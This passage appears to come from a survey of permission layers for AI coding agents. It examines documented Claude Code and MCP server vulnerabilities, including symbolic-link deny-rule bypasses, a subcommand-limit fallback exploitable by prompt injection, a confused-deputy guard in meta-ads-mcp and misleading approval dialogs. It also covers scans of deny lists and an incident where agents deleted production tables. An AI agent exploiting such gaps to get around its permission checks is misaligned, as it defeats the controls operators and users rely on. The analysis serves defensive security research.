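Developers had tried to lock or copy the program's memory during the check. This disrupted or slowed legitimate programs, and some versions had gaps of their own. Watson concluded that the architecture had to change. One option is for the operating system to copy the whole request once and have both the checker and the code that acts on the request use that copy. This doesn't help when the text stays the same but its meaning changes, for example because someone redirects a link. The other option is to put the check inside the operating system, at the point where it has already locked the file or process. *PT-2007-5490 · Unknown · Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit* (2007), Positive Technologies' record for CVE-2007-4302, lists no fixed version, so the toolkit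 may never have been repaired.

An agent's permissions layer has the same built-in weakness because it checks the text of a tool call and then passes that text to another program to interpret.

### Commands with two readings

When an agent proposes a shell command, the permissions layer has to predict from the text what the shell will do. Claude Code checks the file paths in commands that copy or move files. Until November 2026, however, it did not apply the same checks to commands that called the copying program by its full path instead of its short name. The code therefore enforced the policy on copying files for only one way of writing the command. Anthropic fixed this by applying the same checks to both forms, and listed the fix as an ordinary change. Other rules may still have caught such commands.

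The same mistake can occur inside a tool. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes a defect in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's official MCP server for the version-control program Git (CVE-2025-68144). The server was meant to offer a fixed set of operations, such as comparing two versions of a file. But it passed values from the tool call to Git without checking them, and Git could treat a value as an option that changed what the command did. A permissions layer that approved a comparison could therefore have approved a much more powerful operation. Anthropic fixed this in version 2025.12.17 by checking the values first. The paper advises developers of such servers to call a programming library, or at least to start the program without a shell.

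Garfinkel's advice not to duplicate the operating system's work also applies here. Every attempt to imitate how a shell parses a command creates another chance that the permission checker and the shell will interpret the command differently. Lists of forbidden commands are especially fragile for this reason.

### Files with more than one name

GitHub's *Claude Code has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) reports that the agent could read a file despite a deny rule if the project contained a symbolic link to it (CVE-2026-25724). The rule named the right file, but Claude Code didn't strictly apply it to the link's target. Version 2.1.7 fixed the defect.

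The symbolic-link fault that Anthropic repaired in version 2.1.268 was the reverse of this one, with the link's path in the rule and the real path in the request. Fixing one case had left the other unfixed. To cover both, the layer has to resolve both paths before it compares them.

On macOS, some system folders have a second path that begins with /private. Claude Code gives certain system folders extra protection against deletion, even if the user has allowed the delete command. Matins (2026), a digest of its release notes, reported in April that this protection now covered the /private paths too. An operator could restrict mcp-server-git to one repository (a project's files and their history), but the server did not properly check the paths in tool calls against that restriction (CVE-2025-68145). He and colleagues conclude that the check must use the same normalised path as the operation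 that follows.

Even a correctly resolved path is not enough if someone can redirect it after the check. Claude Code had a defect of this kind in how its tool for PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, handled archive extraction. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, a copy of Anthropic's release notes, lists the fix. Watson mentions two research systems with a more general solution. A trusted process looks up and opens the file, then passes the open file to the program, so the program never has to look up the name.

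### Fallbacks that are weaker than the main check

A permissions layer also needs a rule for commands that it cannot fully analyse. If a team has denied a program that sends data over the network, for example, the layer should refuse any command that includes it. According to SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*, the security firm Adversa found that Claude Code would check no more than 50 subcommands in one command. Above that limit, it asked the user for permission instead of refusing.

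This weakened the rule considerably, although the command still could not run automatically. A user who sees an ordinary question has no reason to suspect that a rule forbids the command, and such a long command is hard to read. Refusing every command above the limit would have followed the written policy, but it would have blocked some commands needlessly.

It isn't clear exactly when Anthropic repaired this. Its notes for version 2.1.90, released in April 2026, include a fix for "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation", which VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* identifies as the repair. But the copy of the notes at NewReleases lists that fix among changes to the PowerShell tool, and Adversa's finding concerned the code for Bash, another shell. Both tools may have had the flaw, or Anthropic may have repaired the Bash code in a different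 release.

claudekit (2026), a site that summarises Claude Code releases, reports that a single invalid entry in an organisation's managed settings silently disabled enforcement of the rest. Administrators control these settings, so one typing error could have removed a whole company's restrictions. Claude Code version 2.1.166 fixed this in June 2026.

Version 2.1.90 also fixed a fault at the enforcement point. If a hook refused a call but also produced output in a particular format, Claude Code did not correctly block the call. In November 2026 Anthropic added a setting for developers who build on its harness that makes a hook block the action if the hook fails. Without this setting, the action still runs.

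### A wrong condition in meta-ads-mcp

The MCP server meta-ads-mcp lets agents work with Meta advertising accounts. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54547* (2026) describes how one faulty condition in the server's code can give a stranger somebody else's authority.

The server's operator stores a Meta access token in the server's environment. When a request arrives over the network, a guard looks for two credentials, auth_token and pipeboard_token, and decides whether to let the request through. The operator would expect it to reject anyone who hasn't proved who they are. The guard's actual condition is

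reject if auth_token is absent and pipeboard_token is absent

Each credential can be present or absent, which gives four cases:

| auth_token | pipeboard_token | Guard's verdict | Account used for the tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Reject | None |
| Absent | Present | Admit | The operator's |
| Present | Absent | Admit | Not given by GitLab |
| Present | Present | Admit | Not given by GitLab |

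The second row shows the vulnerability. The guard only checks that pipeboard_token is present, so it accepts any value. The part of the server that identifies the caller doesn't recognise this credential and leaves the identity empty. When a later function needs a Meta token and finds none for the caller, it uses the operator's. A stranger can then read and change the operator's advertising data.

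This makes the server a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority for a requester who lacks it. Meta can't detect the problem because it receives a valid token from the operator's server, just as GitHub in the earlier example can identify only the account behind the agent's token.

Changing "and" to "or" would close the second row, but it would also turn away callers who present only auth_token. A condition that rejects every request without auth_token would close the second row and leave the last two alone. It would be safer still to test for what the later code needs, which is an established identity:

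reject if the server has not established who the caller is

The harm required both the wrong condition in the guard and the fallback to the operator's token. Without the fallback, the stranger's request would have passed the guard and then failed for lack of a token. GitLab rates the severity as high, at 7.4 out of 10, and lists 1.0.115 as the fixed version.

### Checks at the wrong moment

A permission check can be correct but run too early. A harness might apply its list of permitted tools only when it registers them at start-up, on the assumption that no other tool can run later. If a call can still reach an unlisted tool, the list does not restrict anything. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* avoids this with its second check on each call.

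A check can also come too late. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder, and nothing in the folder should take effect until they agree. In a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) confirmed two exceptions in the United States' national vulnerability database. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had agreed (CVE-2025-59536). In versions before 2.0.65, a malicious project could obtain data, including the user's Anthropic keys, before the user had confirmed trust (CVE-2026-21852). Anthropic patched both, but it was still finding steps in the wrong order in late 2026. On October 30 it changed a code-review command to check for trust before running Git, and a week later it stopped additional folders from registering plugin sources until the user had answered a separate trust question about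 them.

Sometimes the layer acts on one component's answer before it has applied all the rules. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, count three repairs to Claude Code for cases where a hook had got past a deny rule, once by approving a call, once by requesting that the user be asked, and once by rewriting the call. In version 2.1.74, Anthropic fixed a fault that let a user's allow rule override an administrator's ask rule. Until November 2026, Claude Code also asked the user about a command that matched an exact ask rule for the session, even if a broader deny rule covered it. Anthropic's documented order puts deny rules first, so a team that relied on the documentation would have expected Claude Code to refuse the command.

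### Permissions that outlast their reasons

A person's approval of an action may stay in force after the situation changes. Rashidi describes research on "lingering authority", where permission for one part of a task remains valid after that part is finished. The PORTICO system addresses this by issuing permissions that expire and withdrawing them as soon as the part is complete.

Claude Code's cloud sessions had a related problem. A session may lose some of its deny and ask rules when it moves from one machine to another. A user may have allowed a broad group of commands only because a deny rule excluded the dangerous ones. Since November 2026, Anthropic has made a session drop its allow rules too if it can't keep all its deny and ask rules, so the user may have to answer some permission prompts again.

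The same month, Anthropic stopped remotely connected clients from moving a session out of the folder where it had started. Claude Code sessions can also send each other messages, and in an earlier release, in June, Anthropic stopped relayed messages from carrying the user's authority. A session now refuses permission requests relayed from another session.

These repairs all tie a permission more closely to the facts that justified it. A more general repair would record those facts with each permission and check that they still hold whenever the agent uses it. This would make the agent somewhat slower and less convenient to use.

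### When the approval question misleads

When the permissions layer requires a person's approval, that person relies on the dialog for the facts. In July 2026 the security company Wiz published a flaw in six coding assistants, which it named GhostApproval. A project could contain a symbolic link with a harmless name that led to a sensitive file outside the project. The assistant would follow the link, but the dialog, if there was one, showed only the harmless name. In some cases the model had identified the real file in its reasoning, but the user never saw this.

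The following responses come from Callahan (2026), in *GhostApproval*. The details need some caution because the account is second-hand and the news site calls its writer a "Forkast mind", which suggests that software wrote it.

| Product | Response by the time of the account |
|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed in Language Server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
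| Google Antigravity | Fixed, CVE number pending |
| Claude Code | Disputed by Anthropic; patched in version 2.1.64 (CVE-2026-39861) |
| Augment | Acknowledged, no fix at disclosure; wrote to the file without asking |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged, no fix at disclosure; wrote first and asked afterwards |

Anthropic argued that the attack fell outside its threat model (the attacks it undertakes to prevent) because users have to trust a folder before a session starts, and here the folder was malicious. It also said that it had added a warning about symbolic links on February 5, nine days before Wiz submitted its report, and that its first rejection had been an automatic reply. Wiz argues that asking for human approval protects nobody if the question is inaccurate.

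Callahan treats the early warning as a sign that Anthropic privately accepted the risk. That doesn't follow, since a vendor can improve a dialog without considering the old one a vulnerability. Anthropic's main argument also has some force. A user who trusts a malicious project and runs its tests may already have given it access to everything the user can reach, and a better dialog wouldn't change that.

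The disagreement depends on what a user agrees to by trusting a folder. If trust covered every action the folder's contents might lead to, the assistant wouldn't need to ask about individual changes. It does ask, so users can reasonably assume their answer applies to the file named in the question. Wiz has the better case on this point. If the written policy requires approval for a change and the user approves a different one, the layer has not enforced the policy, whatever the vendor's threat model.

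Vendors have treated faults in the confirmation step as vulnerabilities before. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) cites CVE-2025-55284, a defect in Claude Code's confirmation boundary. Matins reports a later fix to a display that had hidden part of some commands. In October 2026, Anthropic stopped users from approving a recently blocked call if they couldn't read it in full.

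Wiz recommends that assistants resolve symbolic links before asking for permission, warn the user if the real file is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees. Anthropic now also offers a setting that blocks its file-editing tools from every path outside the working folders.

An approval can have hidden effects even if the dialog describes the action correctly. Coding agents let other programs answer permission questions, such as a phone app or a company's approval service. In Claude Code, an answer can also change the rules, so that a user can choose "always allow" and not see the same question again. Anthropic documents that an answer can't override a deny rule. Fei and colleagues show that this holds for each decision but not for a whole session, because an answer to an unrelated question could weaken the rules that apply to later calls. Someone the user trusts only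 to answer questions can in effect rewrite the policy. The settings file doesn't record who wrote each rule, so the change looks like the user's own.

Fei and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let M(R) be the set of actions that the policy R refuses, and R₀ the operator's original policy. The operator's restrictions survive if every policy R that the session can reach satisfies

M(R) ⊇ M(R₀)

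Everything the original policy refused must stay refused. Software that doesn't record who wrote each rule can safely accept only changes that keep every current refusal in place, while software that does record it can also let each party remove restrictions that only that party had added. Fei and colleagues built a check based on this principle, and it preserved the operator's restrictions in all their attack runs and in 20,000 random runs of a model of the settings. Administrators already have a partial defence because no answer can change managed settings.

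The practical importance of this is harder to judge. Of 70 tools that relay permission questions, including Anthropic's own Remote Control, 5 accepted rule changes written by the remote side, 25 let the remote side choose among changes the software proposed, and 37 passed on only a decision. The researchers couldn't classify the other 3. The route exists in widely used software, but only two of the 2,227 plugins they collected from marketplaces sent any rule changes.

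### Why advisories cannot give a failure rate

An advisory with a confirmed fix is strong evidence that a defect existed and of how it worked, but not of how common such defects are. Even counting the published ones takes a lot of work. When He and colleagues searched the CVE catalogue for MCP vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026, they found 119 records. Removing duplicates and invalid entries left 108, of which 72 used "MCP" to mean something else. Another 8 mentioned the protocol only in passing and 4 were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

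Of these 24 vulnerabilities, 21 were rated critical or high. Insufficient input checking contributed to 18, inadequate access control to 4 and gaps in the protocol itself to 3, with some overlap. The proportion of severe ratings can't be applied to all MCP vulnerabilities, because researchers have more reason to look for serious flaws and request CVE numbers for them, and many minor repairs appear only in release notes. With so few records, one product can also shift the totals, and mcp-server-git alone accounts for 3 of the 14 critical entries. He et al. warn against drawing conclusions about MCP software in general.

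A failure rate would also need a denominator, such as the number of servers examined or the number of forbidden calls that agents attempted, and the CVE catalogue contains neither. Comparing vendors by their number of advisories is misleading for the same reason, and a vendor that fixes defects without disclosing them would look safer. Claude Code appears often in this kind of evidence partly because Anthropic publishes a detailed changelog and many researchers study the product.

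Severity ratings also have limits. CVE-2026-25724 is rated low, although it broke the kind of deny rule that the team in the running example relies on to protect its .env file.

Hacking contests have also confirmed defects. Pwn2Own Berlin added a category for coding agents in 2026. Entries had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, and the rules excluded any attack that needed permissions switched off. Rashidi reports that contestants demonstrated real vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and that several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendors already knew about. Such attacks can therefore succeed even without careless settings. But contestants choose their targets and prepare for them, so their success rate is a poor measure of the risk in everyday use.

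Some lasting weaknesses never get an advisory because no product is defective. Salomon and colleagues, of the security vendor Bluebear Security, describe three developers who had turned off approval questions for coding agents that could reach credentials for production databases. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. Both were temporary tables that the developers had meant to delete, so the company lost nothing and closed the matter. But nothing would have stopped an agent from deleting an important table the same way.

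Every component in this case worked as documented, so there was no faulty version to list and no update to install. Salomon and colleagues propose that organisations keep a record of such a combination of components until someone removes the access, adds a check or formally accepts the risk. They would close the record only after testing that the agent can no longer cause the effect unchecked, because the same weakness may reappear through a different command.

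Their employer could benefit if companies started tracking a new category of finding, and they haven't released the records behind the example. They also say the example doesn't show how common such cases are. The argument holds without it, though, because a product defect has to exist before it can be given a CVE number. Installing every available update would have left those production databases just as exposed.

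## Scans of permission settings in public code repositories

An update can fix defective code, but it doesn't change the permission rules a team has written. Many teams publish these rules on GitHub with the rest of their project, so researchers can collect thousands of them and check what they would block. Such scans are good evidence of how people write policies for coding agents, but they cover only the written policy, so researchers have to infer what the teams intended.

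### Blocking a command without blocking its effect

A deny list names commands that an agent may never run. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested whether such lists prevent the effects they were presumably written to prevent. They searched GitHub for projects with deny lists and found 24,453 for Claude Code, 1,253 for OpenCode and 142 for Codex, where the feature was still experimental. They tested a random 1,000 of the Claude Code lists, 573 OpenCode lists and 136 Codex lists, which together contain 13,332 rules, or about eight per list. Most of the lists belong to obscure projects, and only 11 of the projects had 1,000 or more stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again.

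One list resembles the running example. The developers of an open-source project wanted to keep the agent from displaying .env files, so they denied six common programs for viewing or searching text whenever a command mentioned such a file. The list omits several other standard programs that can display the same file.

To look for such omissions in every list, Chen and Lin defined each goal by its effect on the file system instead of by a command. They chose seven effects: displaying a file's contents, writing to a file, creating, deleting or copying a file, and changing its access permissions or its owner. If a list blocked at least one command that produces an effect, they assumed that whoever wrote it wanted to prevent that effect. They counted the effect as fully blocked only if no other command on the machine could produce it.

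Their program, ShellSieve, tested the commands on a standard Linux system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each command's documentation and proposed ways to produce one of the seven effects with that command alone. ShellSieve then ran each proposal in a sandbox. To test whether a command could display a file, for example, it put a random marker in the file and checked whether the marker appeared in the output. If a proposal failed, the model received the error message and had up to five rounds to correct the proposal. Finally, ShellSieve compared each deny list with the commands that had worked. Running the proposals avoids a weakness of having a second model judge them, since both models may be wrong about a command in the same way.

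Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists that blocked one way of producing an effect left another way open, depending on the effect. Each percentage is a share of the lists that tried to block that effect, not of all 1,709 lists. The problem was common for all three agents, with no rate below 46 percent. The most popular projects had the lowest rates for four of the seven effects, but 11 projects are too few to show that popular projects write better rules.

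Completing the lists would take a lot of work:

| Effect to prevent | Further commands to deny, on average |
|---|---|
| Displaying a file | 217 |
| Creating a file | 98 |
| Writing to a file | 97 |
| Deleting a file | 54 |
| Copying a file | 39 |
| Changing a file's owner or group | 11 |
| Changing a file's access permissions | 3 |

These numbers are minimums for the system tested, because the model probably missed some commands. But the percentages may overstate how often the people who wrote the settings failed to do what they intended. If a team denies a programming language's interpreter because it can run anything, Chen and Lin's method assumes the team meant to prevent reading, writing and deleting files in general, which the team may never have considered. Chen and Lin did not interview anyone who wrote the settings.

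The list's purpose also matters. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who knows the list and controls which commands the agent proposes. A short list can still help a team that only wants to catch an agent's ordinary mistakes. Anthropic says a deny rule for shell commands covers the form that Claude usually produces, but warns that the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

The layer may still ask the user to approve a command that gets past the deny list. Chen and Lin give this safeguard little weight, citing Anthropic's figure that users approve 93 percent of requests. But most requests may be harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often users approve dangerous ones.

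### Why permitting is easier than forbidding

Let C(e) be the set of all commands on a machine that can produce an unwanted effect e. A deny list D and an allow list A have to meet different conditions to prevent it:

D prevents e only if C(e) ⊆ D

A prevents e only if A ∩ C(e) = ∅

To block an effect, a deny list has to include every command that can produce it. Whoever writes the list needs to know all of those commands, and their number grows whenever someone installs another program. Whoever writes an allow list only has to check that none of the listed commands can produce the effect, provided the permissions layer blocks everything else. If the layer instead prompts a person for approval, the protection also depends on that person's answer.

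Gaps in a deny list also tend to go unnoticed, which is one reason Saltzer and Schroeder preferred default deny. Chen and Lin studied why people leave commands off these lists. For most of the effects, less widely installed commands were more likely to get past the lists, which suggests that the people writing them had not thought of those commands or did not know them. For deletion, though, how widely a command was installed made almost no difference.

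They also argue that the people who write these lists deliberately leave out commands with several uses, because forbidding them would disrupt normal work. The 35 commands that could produce more than one of the effects got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the 109 commands that could produce only one. This is weaker support than it seems, because a command with more effects has more chances to get past a list, even if nobody weighed its benefits. The explanation is still plausible, since few teams could work with an agent that isn't allowed to copy files.

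Anthropic's own developers have run into the same difficulty. Claude Code has an auto mode in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. A built-in list covers programs that can run arbitrary code, such as shells and language interpreters, and a user's allow rule cannot exempt them from review in this mode. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a text-processing program that is present on practically every Linux machine and can also start other programs. They reported this to Anthropic, which was still considering the report when they published.

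An allow list takes time and patience. Under Anthropic's rules, a command made of several parts runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies. For programs whose purpose is to run other programs, Anthropic recommends a separate allow rule for each inner command. A developer who tires of the prompts can write one broad rule instead, but a rule that allows an interpreter allows nearly everything the interpreter can do. The set A then includes a member of C(e) for almost any e, so the allow list loses its advantage over a deny list.

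### Security rules written as text for the model

Some rules don't fit either kind of list because they depend on what a file contains or why the agent is acting. Developers often write these in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code gives to the model. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, describes such an instruction as a preference and a permission rule as a control.

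Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many of these written rules Claude Code could enforce with its built-in controls. Yan collected CLAUDE.md files from 481 public repositories and searched them for words such as "must" and "never", which yielded 4,661 possible rules. A language model classified 870 of these as concerning security or privacy, then compared each of the 870 with a table of the controls that Anthropic documents, including permission rules and sandbox settings. Yan excluded hooks because developers usually have to write code for them.

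Only 4.4 to 16.6 percent of the security rules had a matching control. The lower figure comes from a strict standard, under which the control has to cover the same action, target, condition and approval as the written rule, without also blocking many safe actions. The higher figure comes from the model's own labels. It is too high because the model tended to count a security rule as matched if a permission rule could recognise the command, even when the permission rule could not check the security rule's condition.

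A ban on a specific command passes the strict standard, because a deny rule can express it. "Never commit secrets" fails, because the built-in controls can check a command or a path but cannot search a change for secrets. A rule that the agent may publish a package only as part of a release also fails, because a deny rule would block every publication and an ask rule would interrupt every one.

So a developer can't simply move most of these rules into the settings file. The 4.4 percent counts only rules with an exact equivalent, though, and other rules could get some protection if developers accepted some inconvenience. A team might accept a question before every publication, for example, especially if it publishes rarely. That control would give it real protection, but Yan counts it as no match.

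To check the labels, Yan had two security practitioners independently classify the same 180 passages without seeing the model's answers. Of the 115 passages that both considered security rules, they agreed on whether a control matched in 111. Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This shows that people can apply Yan's standard consistently, though others might prefer a different standard.

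The search for rule words missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that a practitioner read in full. GitHub's search also returned at most 1,000 files, ranked by relevance, so the sample was not random. Yan did not check whether the teams had enforced their rules in some other way. Even where a matching control existed, the team may not have switched it on.

Written instructions can affect an agent's work without giving any such protection. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file while they worked on small programming projects. Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. Dhuri also tested whether the file kept agents from crossing certain boundaries, but a scripting mistake left a separate gate switched on at the three boundaries involving web requests, so the experiment couldn't show whether the file worked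 at those three.

### Broad permissions and a misread exception

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) looked for settings that give an agent more power than it may need. They scanned 3,171 public repositories found through GitHub topics, lists of recommended projects and plugin marketplaces. Of these, 511 were mainly collections of skills (packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for particular tasks). The other 2,660 combined at least two kinds of component, such as skills, hooks and MCP servers.

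| Finding | Setups affected, out of 2,660 | Share of setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server package with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | 24.5% |
| Skill with broad advance permission to use tools | 101 (3.8%) | 5.1% |
| Settings file with broad permission to run programs | 67 (2.5%) | 12.6% |
| At least one of these | 409 (15.4%) | Not given |

Fewer than half of the setups had any MCP configuration, and the rest could not have had the problem, so the 9.8 percent understates how common it is among setups that use MCP. If a package has no fixed version, the server's code can change without anyone editing the settings, which is a common cause of drift.

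A broad permission is a misconfiguration only if the team intended something narrower. A developer who runs an agent in a disposable container may have good reason to let it run anything. A scan of files cannot show whether an agent needs a permission, because someone has to test that on the running system.

To check their findings, Kapner and colleagues applied the same definitions to fresh copies of the repositories with a second program and used a language model to label the disputed cases. One of the researchers then reviewed the results by hand. The researcher agreed with 93.3 percent of the labels overall (kappa 0.76), but with only 70.7 percent of the 157 labels assigned by the model (kappa 0.23, not much better than chance). These cases were too few to affect the totals much. Accepting or rejecting all of them changes the share of setups with any reported problem, including some minor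 format errors, only from 17.8 to 18.3 percent.

The scanner and the program that checked it made the same mistake about find, so comparing their results did not reveal the error. Find is a standard program that searches folders but can also delete files or start other programs. Many developers allow the agent to use it with any options, and both programs counted such a rule as permission to run anything. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, a broad allow rule for find does not approve its more dangerous actions, and in the ordinary mode Claude Code still asks before running them.

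Kapner and colleagues removed 62 findings after noticing that both programs, written by the same team, misinterpreted a rule in the same way. Agreement between the programs therefore could not expose the error. Two permission layers that use the same faulty parser have the same weakness. Kapner and colleagues corrected this error, but they did not test the remaining patterns exhaustively or review enough unflagged repositories to estimate how many problems the scanner missed.

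*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports another scan, of 10,008 repositories, which found permission declarations in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files. Madatha calls this figure only indicative because the program that read the files was fragile. The share is also low partly because the count includes instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, where permission rules don't belong. Many developers do write such rules, since Chen and Lin found 24,453 repositories with Claude Code deny lists.

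Madatha also found that 58 percent of these files had never changed since they were added, partly because most were only a few months old. Still, a rule that nobody revisits is more likely to become wrong as the project and the agent change. Madatha works for a technology company and proposes his own tool for managing these files.

### Which settings file applies

The same rule can have different effects in different files. Claude Code reads settings from several places, which Anthropic ranks from highest to lowest:

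1. settings that an organisation manages
2. settings that a user gives on the command line for one session
3. the user's local file for the project
4. the file that the project's developers share
5. the user's general file for all projects

When a setting takes a single value, the value from the highest-priority source normally applies. Claude Code instead merges the lists of permission rules from different sources and checks deny rules first, so a developer's personal allow rule cannot cancel the team's rule against reading .env.

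The ranking doesn't help if Claude Code ignores a setting in a particular file. For example, the bypassPermissions mode skips permission prompts. A team might make it the default in the project's shared settings file because its agents normally run in an isolated container. Before Claude Code 2.1.257, the setting took effect from any file, so a colleague who opened the project on an ordinary laptop could also have worked without prompts. From that version on, the same line has no effect in a shared or local project file, so the colleague sees the usual prompts.

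The change makes it harder for a project to weaken protection on other people's machines. It also means that interpreting the line requires knowing which version of Claude Code read it. Kapner and colleagues left this setting out of their main counts because it needed separate interpretation.

Anthropic's explanations of precedence have also varied. In one version of its settings page, Anthropic gave the example of an action that a user allows and a project denies, and wrote that the project's setting takes precedence. In another, it wrote that permission rules merge instead of overriding each other. The action in this example is refused under both explanations, but they differ if the user denies an action and the project allows it. A reader who knew only about precedence would expect that action to go ahead, whereas the user's deny rule still blocks it when the rules merge.

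Keeping up with such details takes effort. Soldani checked a handbook against Anthropic's documentation in August 2026 and again in November. In less than three months, Anthropic had added 41 pages to the documentation and removed 29, leaving 203.

### Whether users are to blame

These scans give some reason to think people should read the documentation and write better rules. Anthropic documents the limits of both CLAUDE.md and deny rules for shell commands. A developer who allows every shell command has usually done so deliberately, and can't reasonably blame the product for running them.

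Research on conventional software gives reasons for doubt. Yan cites work on usable security, the study of how people use security tools, which treats errors like these as a design problem because a tool should help people make safe choices. Yan also cites an earlier finding that when people state access rules in ordinary language, they often intend more than the system can represent. Saltzer and Schroeder gave much the same warning in 1975. Madatha cites Rahman and colleagues, who studied scripts that configure servers and found that security weaknesses persist when organisations don't manage changes with discipline. On that evidence, an organisation's procedures are partly responsible for a faulty line, whoever typed it. None of this work measured how often a coding agent's settings go wrong because of the product's design.

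The scans give more direct evidence that carelessness can't fully explain errors in permission settings, because specialists who study these settings closely made the same kind of mistake. Anthropic's developers left a program off their own list. Kapner and colleagues misread the rule for find, although they were studying permission rules. Yan's table of controls listed one setting as restricting the agent's access to folders, but the setting grants access to more of them. Yan found this error in a later check, along with an omitted feature and an imprecise entry, and none of the three changed a label. Soldani lists 21 widely repeated claims about Claude Code that are wrong, incomplete or the reverse of the truth.

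Users also get too little feedback. Mistakes in ordinary code often cause a failed test or an error message, but a developer who writes a security rule in CLAUDE.md gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it. Claude Code gives more feedback on permission rules. It warns at start-up if a deny rule names a tool it doesn't recognise, and users can open a list of all their rules and the files they came from. But it also accepts path rules for Write and its Grep search tool, and never applies them.

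Yan suggests that products show next to each written rule whether a control enforces it, and mark unenforced rules as advice. Kapner and colleagues would like products to display what a permission covers once deny rules, trust and the sandbox take effect. Neither group has tested whether its suggestion would reduce errors.

Users deserve blame for a failure only to the extent that reasonable care could have prevented it. Someone who reads the rules before allowing an interpreter can understand the risk. But nobody can be expected to remember 217 more commands that display a file, so a team that wants to protect .env needs a different kind of control, such as a sandbox. Vendors that offer deny lists should explain this limitation where people write them.

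### What was running

Kapner and colleagues distinguish between whether a file contains a rule, what the rule means in the product, and whether a real installation uses it. Their scan establishes the first, and their reading of the documentation helps with the second. They did not measure whether real installations use the rules, and neither did Yan or Chen and Lin.

The permission settings in a public repository can differ greatly from those an agent runs under. Anthropic explains that an organisation's managed settings can make Claude Code ignore permission rules from user, project and local files. Allow rules in a project's shared file take effect only after each developer trusts the folder, while deny rules apply at once. A developer may also have personal rules that never appear in the project. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a guide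 for researchers who study coding agents through public repositories, notes that some developers keep their settings in a separate repository. It also suggests using permission settings to compare projects that give agents much autonomy with projects that supervise them closely. This would sort projects by their written policies, which may differ from how their agents ran.

The team in the running example could have the same problem. Suppose it puts its deny rule for .env in the project's shared settings file, and a scanner correctly records it. A developer then starts a cloud session on Anthropic's servers that opens this repository together with another one. According to Anthropic, such a session does not read permission rules from either repository's shared file. Unless the organisation's managed settings contain the same rule, the session runs without it.

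## Security audits of tool servers

Permission rules on the developer's side control which tool calls leave the harness. An MCP server that receives a call must check again whether to allow it, because other programs may be able to call the server too. The server often holds the credentials for a mail account or a customer database, so an error there can expose data even if the harness works correctly.

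A local server is a program that the harness starts on the developer's machine, usually with all the developer's permissions. A remote server has a network address, and anyone who can reach that address can send it requests.

### How a remote server should check a call

Many remote servers identify callers through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The MCP client (the part of the harness that talks to the server) gets its access from an authorization server, which logs the user in. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, describe the process in phases, which come down to five steps:

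1. The client sends a request without any proof of identity. The MCP server refuses it and names the authorization server to use.
2. The client registers with the authorization server and gives a callback address, where it wants to receive the result of the login.
3. The client opens the user's browser. The user logs in and sees a consent page, which asks whether this client may have access.
4. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends a single-use code to the callback address.
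5. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every later request.

A program on a user's machine can't reliably keep a permanent password secret, so an addition to OAuth called PKCE protects the exchange. The client generates a new secret for each login, sends only a value derived from it in step 3, and must send the secret itself in step 5. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without that secret.

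Holding a token doesn't settle whether a particular call may run. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts the protocol, explains that the authorization server establishes who the user is and what they have granted, while the MCP server decides whether to accept each call. In symbols:

allow(call) only if valid(token) and audience(token) = this server and needed(tool) ⊆ scope(token) and policy(call) = allow

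A token's audience is the server that the authorization server issued it for, and its scope is the list of permissions it carries. A calendar server should therefore refuse a genuine token meant for a file server. It should also refuse to delete an appointment if the token covers only reading. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that developers still often leave out the audience check.

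The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes login optional. This version of the specification was in force when researchers carried out most of the studies below. Remote servers that support login should follow the OAuth rules, but local servers that exchange messages directly with the harness should not.

### Flaws in servers that have a login

Zhou and colleagues used two search engines that index internet-connected machines to find remote servers, and confirmed that 7,973 were live. Of these, 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised automatic registration, which lets a client complete step 2 without a person. Their tests required this feature. After removing duplicates and servers they couldn't test, they had 119 left.

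The researchers' software recorded complete logins and checked them for nine flaws. To test for some of these flaws, it also changed one detail of a request and checked whether the server still accepted it. They then verified every finding by hand. All 119 servers had at least one flaw.

| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any callback address | 114 |
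| The login works without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show the callback address | 72 |
| The server accepts a callback address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| The server accepts a client that never registered | 12 |
| The server uses PKCE with the client but not with a further service behind it | 12 |
| An outsider can alter the data that says where to send the login result | 7 |
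| A login code works more than once | 6 |
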